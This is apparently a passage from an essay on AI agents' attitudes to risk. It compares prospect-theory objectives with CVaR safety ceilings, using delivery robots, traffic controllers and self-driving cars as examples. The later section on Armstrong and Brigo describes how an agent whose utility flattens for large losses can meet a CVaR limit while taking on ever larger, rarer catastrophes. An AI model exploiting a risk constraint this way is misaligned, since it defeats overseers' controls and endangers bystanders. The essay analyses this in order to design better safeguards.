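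Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good outcomes, so its developers should set its attitude to risk or restrict it heavily. Human professions have both arrangements. A client and a personal assistant can agree on almost any terms, but a lawyer has to follow professional standards whatever the client wants. A proxy agent that copies a reckless user will also be reckless, and may harm other people.

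Dinner is an easy case because Kate bears all the risk. The argument for copying her attitude to risk weakens as more of the harm falls on other people. For example, a pedestrian doesn't benefit from a delivery robot that shares its owner's appetite for risk. Safety engineers worry mostly about harm to others.

An agent that copies a person's risk attitude can even leave that person worse off. Suppose a traffic controller can delay a driver by five minutes every day, or by seven minutes on 80% of days and not at all on the rest. With the reference point at no delay, the second plan has a CPT certainty equivalent of 4.4 minutes, so a CPT controller chooses it. Over 250 working days, the driver waits for about 1,400 minutes instead of 1,250. The driver might well choose the second plan for a single trip, but over a year of commuting they experience delays at their real frequency, whatever weight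 they would give it in advance.

A designer therefore has more reason to adopt CPT's value function than its probability weighting curve. If delay beyond the usual amount especially annoys a driver, that annoyance is part of the driver's experience, and a controller that serves the driver should count it. But a distorted probability may be only a mistake about how often something will happen.

### Whose attitude, and how anyone would know it

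Someone also has to find out the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's answers about hypothetical gambles don't predict their actual choices, and that different ways of measuring attitudes to risk give inconsistent results. The 1992 parameters came from such gambles. People also differ in what they dislike about risk. Some want to avoid the worst outcomes, some object only when the odds are unknown, and some think very improbable events should be ignored.

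A single set of CPT parameters is unlikely to suit everyone. Lepel and Barakat cite a survey of 53 countries in which the estimated parameters reflected economic and cultural differences, and the probability weights also differed between men and women. An agent tuned to the preferences of the median American student in 1992 might poorly represent those of a patient in another country.

In their impact statement, Lepel and Barakat warn that designers may specify the value or weighting functions wrongly, that functions learned from data may reinforce undesirable biases, and that others may use models of human behaviour to manipulate people. They say any system that deals with people would need careful calibration and validation, openness about its assumptions, and safeguards. They also acknowledge that fixed CPT functions don't adapt when preferences change.

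An explicit CPT model is arguably easier to explain than an opaque reward learned entirely from human feedback, because a user can ask what the reference point is and argue with the answer. But a CVaR ceiling is also explicit, and it has fewer parameters to explain.

Human-like attitudes to risk might also make an agent easier to predict, since people could ask what they would do in its place. No experiment seems to have tested this for CPT agents, and it may not hold, because the best CPT policy may choose randomly between two routes, and an agent that re-evaluates its CPT value may abandon its plan halfway. A bystander mainly needs to know what the agent will never do, and a published CVaR limit provides part of that information.

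### Modelling people without copying them

CPT's clearest safety benefit is in helping an agent predict people while it chooses its own actions by another criterion. For example, one application that Lepel and Barakat list is a study of building evacuation, where a better model of how people choose under threat can help designers plan for emergencies. The building's control system does not need to have the same biases as the crowd.

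Self-driving cars face a similar problem. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) notes that human drivers may accept different risks when they think of "gaining time" than when they think of "avoiding being late". Suppose a driver at a junction can wait, which means a two-minute delay, or pull out, which means a delay of 4.4 minutes or none with equal probability. If the driver expected no delay, CPT treats pulling out as equivalent to a certain loss of 1.8 minutes, so it predicts that the driver pulls out. If the driver expected a 4.4-minute delay, both options are gains, and CPT predicts that the driver waits. A car that models other drivers as minimising their average delay would predict waiting in both cases, so it could fail to anticipate a driver in a hurry pulling out. The car can use the CPT prediction and still choose its own speed under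 a CVaR constraint on collisions.

Waldner and colleagues build this separation into simple games with two players and two actions each, in which the human players have CPT preferences and the AI players maximise expected reward. They also simulate learning agents that represent humans and therefore have CPT preferences. They present the work as an early analytical framework, not a prediction of how people and AI systems will behave. They worry that human biases may give one side a systematic advantage. This is a further argument against copying those biases, because a proxy that would pay 8 for a lottery ticket worth 1 on average is easy to exploit for any opponent that knows its parameters.

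CPT can also help an agent learn what people want. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* compares learners that infer a robot's reward from people's choices between uncertain outcomes. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive users, the learners that assumed CPT had substantially lower regret than those that assumed expected utility. Regret here is the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. CPT's advantage depends on how closely the users' choices follow it, so its size may not carry over to other people.

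Suppose a user says that a 1% chance of a collision is as bad as a guaranteed 10-minute delay, and that the badness of a delay is proportional to its length. A learner that takes the probability at face value infers that a collision is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. A learner that accounts for the user giving a 1% chance a weight of 4% infers 250 minutes.

But correcting the bias can make the robot less careful than its user. If the robot minimises average cost with the corrected figure, it accepts a 1% chance of a collision to save anything over 2.5 minutes, while the user would have wanted to save at least 10. The correction is right if the user misjudged the odds, but it erases a real preference if the user dreads collisions more than their frequency suggests. We can't tell from a fitted curve which is the case. For harm that also falls on pedestrians, keeping the larger figure or adding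 a ceiling on risk seems wiser than assuming that the user's caution was a mistake.

### A CPT objective under a CVaR ceiling

The two criteria can also be combined. The agent maximises a CPT value subject to a CVaR ceiling on harm, which is totalled separately, and the ceiling excludes policies that are too dangerous. This hybrid suits an assistant whose user bears the ordinary gains and losses while other people bear the harm, because the user's attitude to risk affects only the choice among permitted policies. The ceiling corrects only some of CPT's faults.

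| Fault of a CPT objective | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Large gains can offset a catastrophe | Removes it, because gains don't enter the total of harm |
| Catastrophes can be frequent | Limits their frequency, if costs are never negative |
| The agent gambles to avoid a likely loss | Excludes only gambles that exceed the ceiling |
| Choices depend on the reference point | Remains among permitted policies |
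| Long shots are attractive | Remains for rewards |
| The agent may abandon its plan | Remains, and re-checking the ceiling can add another reversal |
| The best policy is hard to compute | Remains |

The hybrid's ceiling of 60 at a tail fraction of 5% prevents the delivery robot's most reckless choice, pushing through the corridor. If the CPT objective still includes harm, however, the robot can gamble below the ceiling. For example, it would prefer a third route that costs 60 or 32 with equal probability to the detour at 45, even though the third route costs 46 on average. The ceiling keeps the damage from such choices small. Removing harm from the CPT objective and penalizing its average separately would prevent them.

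A CVaR limit may fail more seriously when the agent can choose how large and how rare its catastrophes are. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) studied traders whose utility flattens for large losses, as CPT's value function does. They proved that a CVaR limit can leave such a trader's maximum achievable utility unchanged.

The trader sells insurance against rare events. A promise to pay 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand costs 1 on average, as does a promise to pay a million with a probability of one in a million. Both have a CVaR of 20 at the 5% level, so a ceiling on CVaR doesn't distinguish between them. But with CPT's value function and no probability weighting, the first promise lowers the trader's objective by 0.98 and the second by only 0.43. If buyers pay more per unit of expected loss for protection against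 rarer events, the trader can earn more, with a smaller reduction in the objective and the same CVaR, by insuring against ever larger and rarer catastrophes.

The theorem assumes that the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a market price, that losses have no limit, and that the price of protection relative to its probability rises without bound in the worst states. It also leaves out probability weighting. With the 1992 weights, the second promise lowers the objective by 31.1 and the first by 8.3, so the weighting curve makes the method less attractive, and the theorem doesn't show what a full CPT agent would do. The theorem hardly applies to a delivery robot, because the robot's possible cost has a maximum and there is no market for its accidents. An automated trading or insurance agent would come much closer to meeting its assumptions.

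Armstrong and Brigo point out that a flattened utility for losses can be rational for someone who doesn't bear them. A trader who brings down a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, but not the bank's money. A reward function can put an agent in the same position. In the crowd experiment, a robot that hit a pedestrian lost only the chance of further progress. A designer should therefore check how much reward the agent loses in a catastrophe under any objective, including plain average return.

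Their own remedy replaces the CVaR limit with one based on a second utility function that penalises large losses more than proportionally. A ceiling on the average squared cost would do this, since the average is 1,000 for the first promise and a million for the second. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) proposes keeping value-at-risk or CVaR but imposing the limit throughout the trading period instead of once at the start. That would be harder to apply to a robot mid-episode, because a limit that both routes meet before the trip can rule out every action once the robot reaches a blockage.
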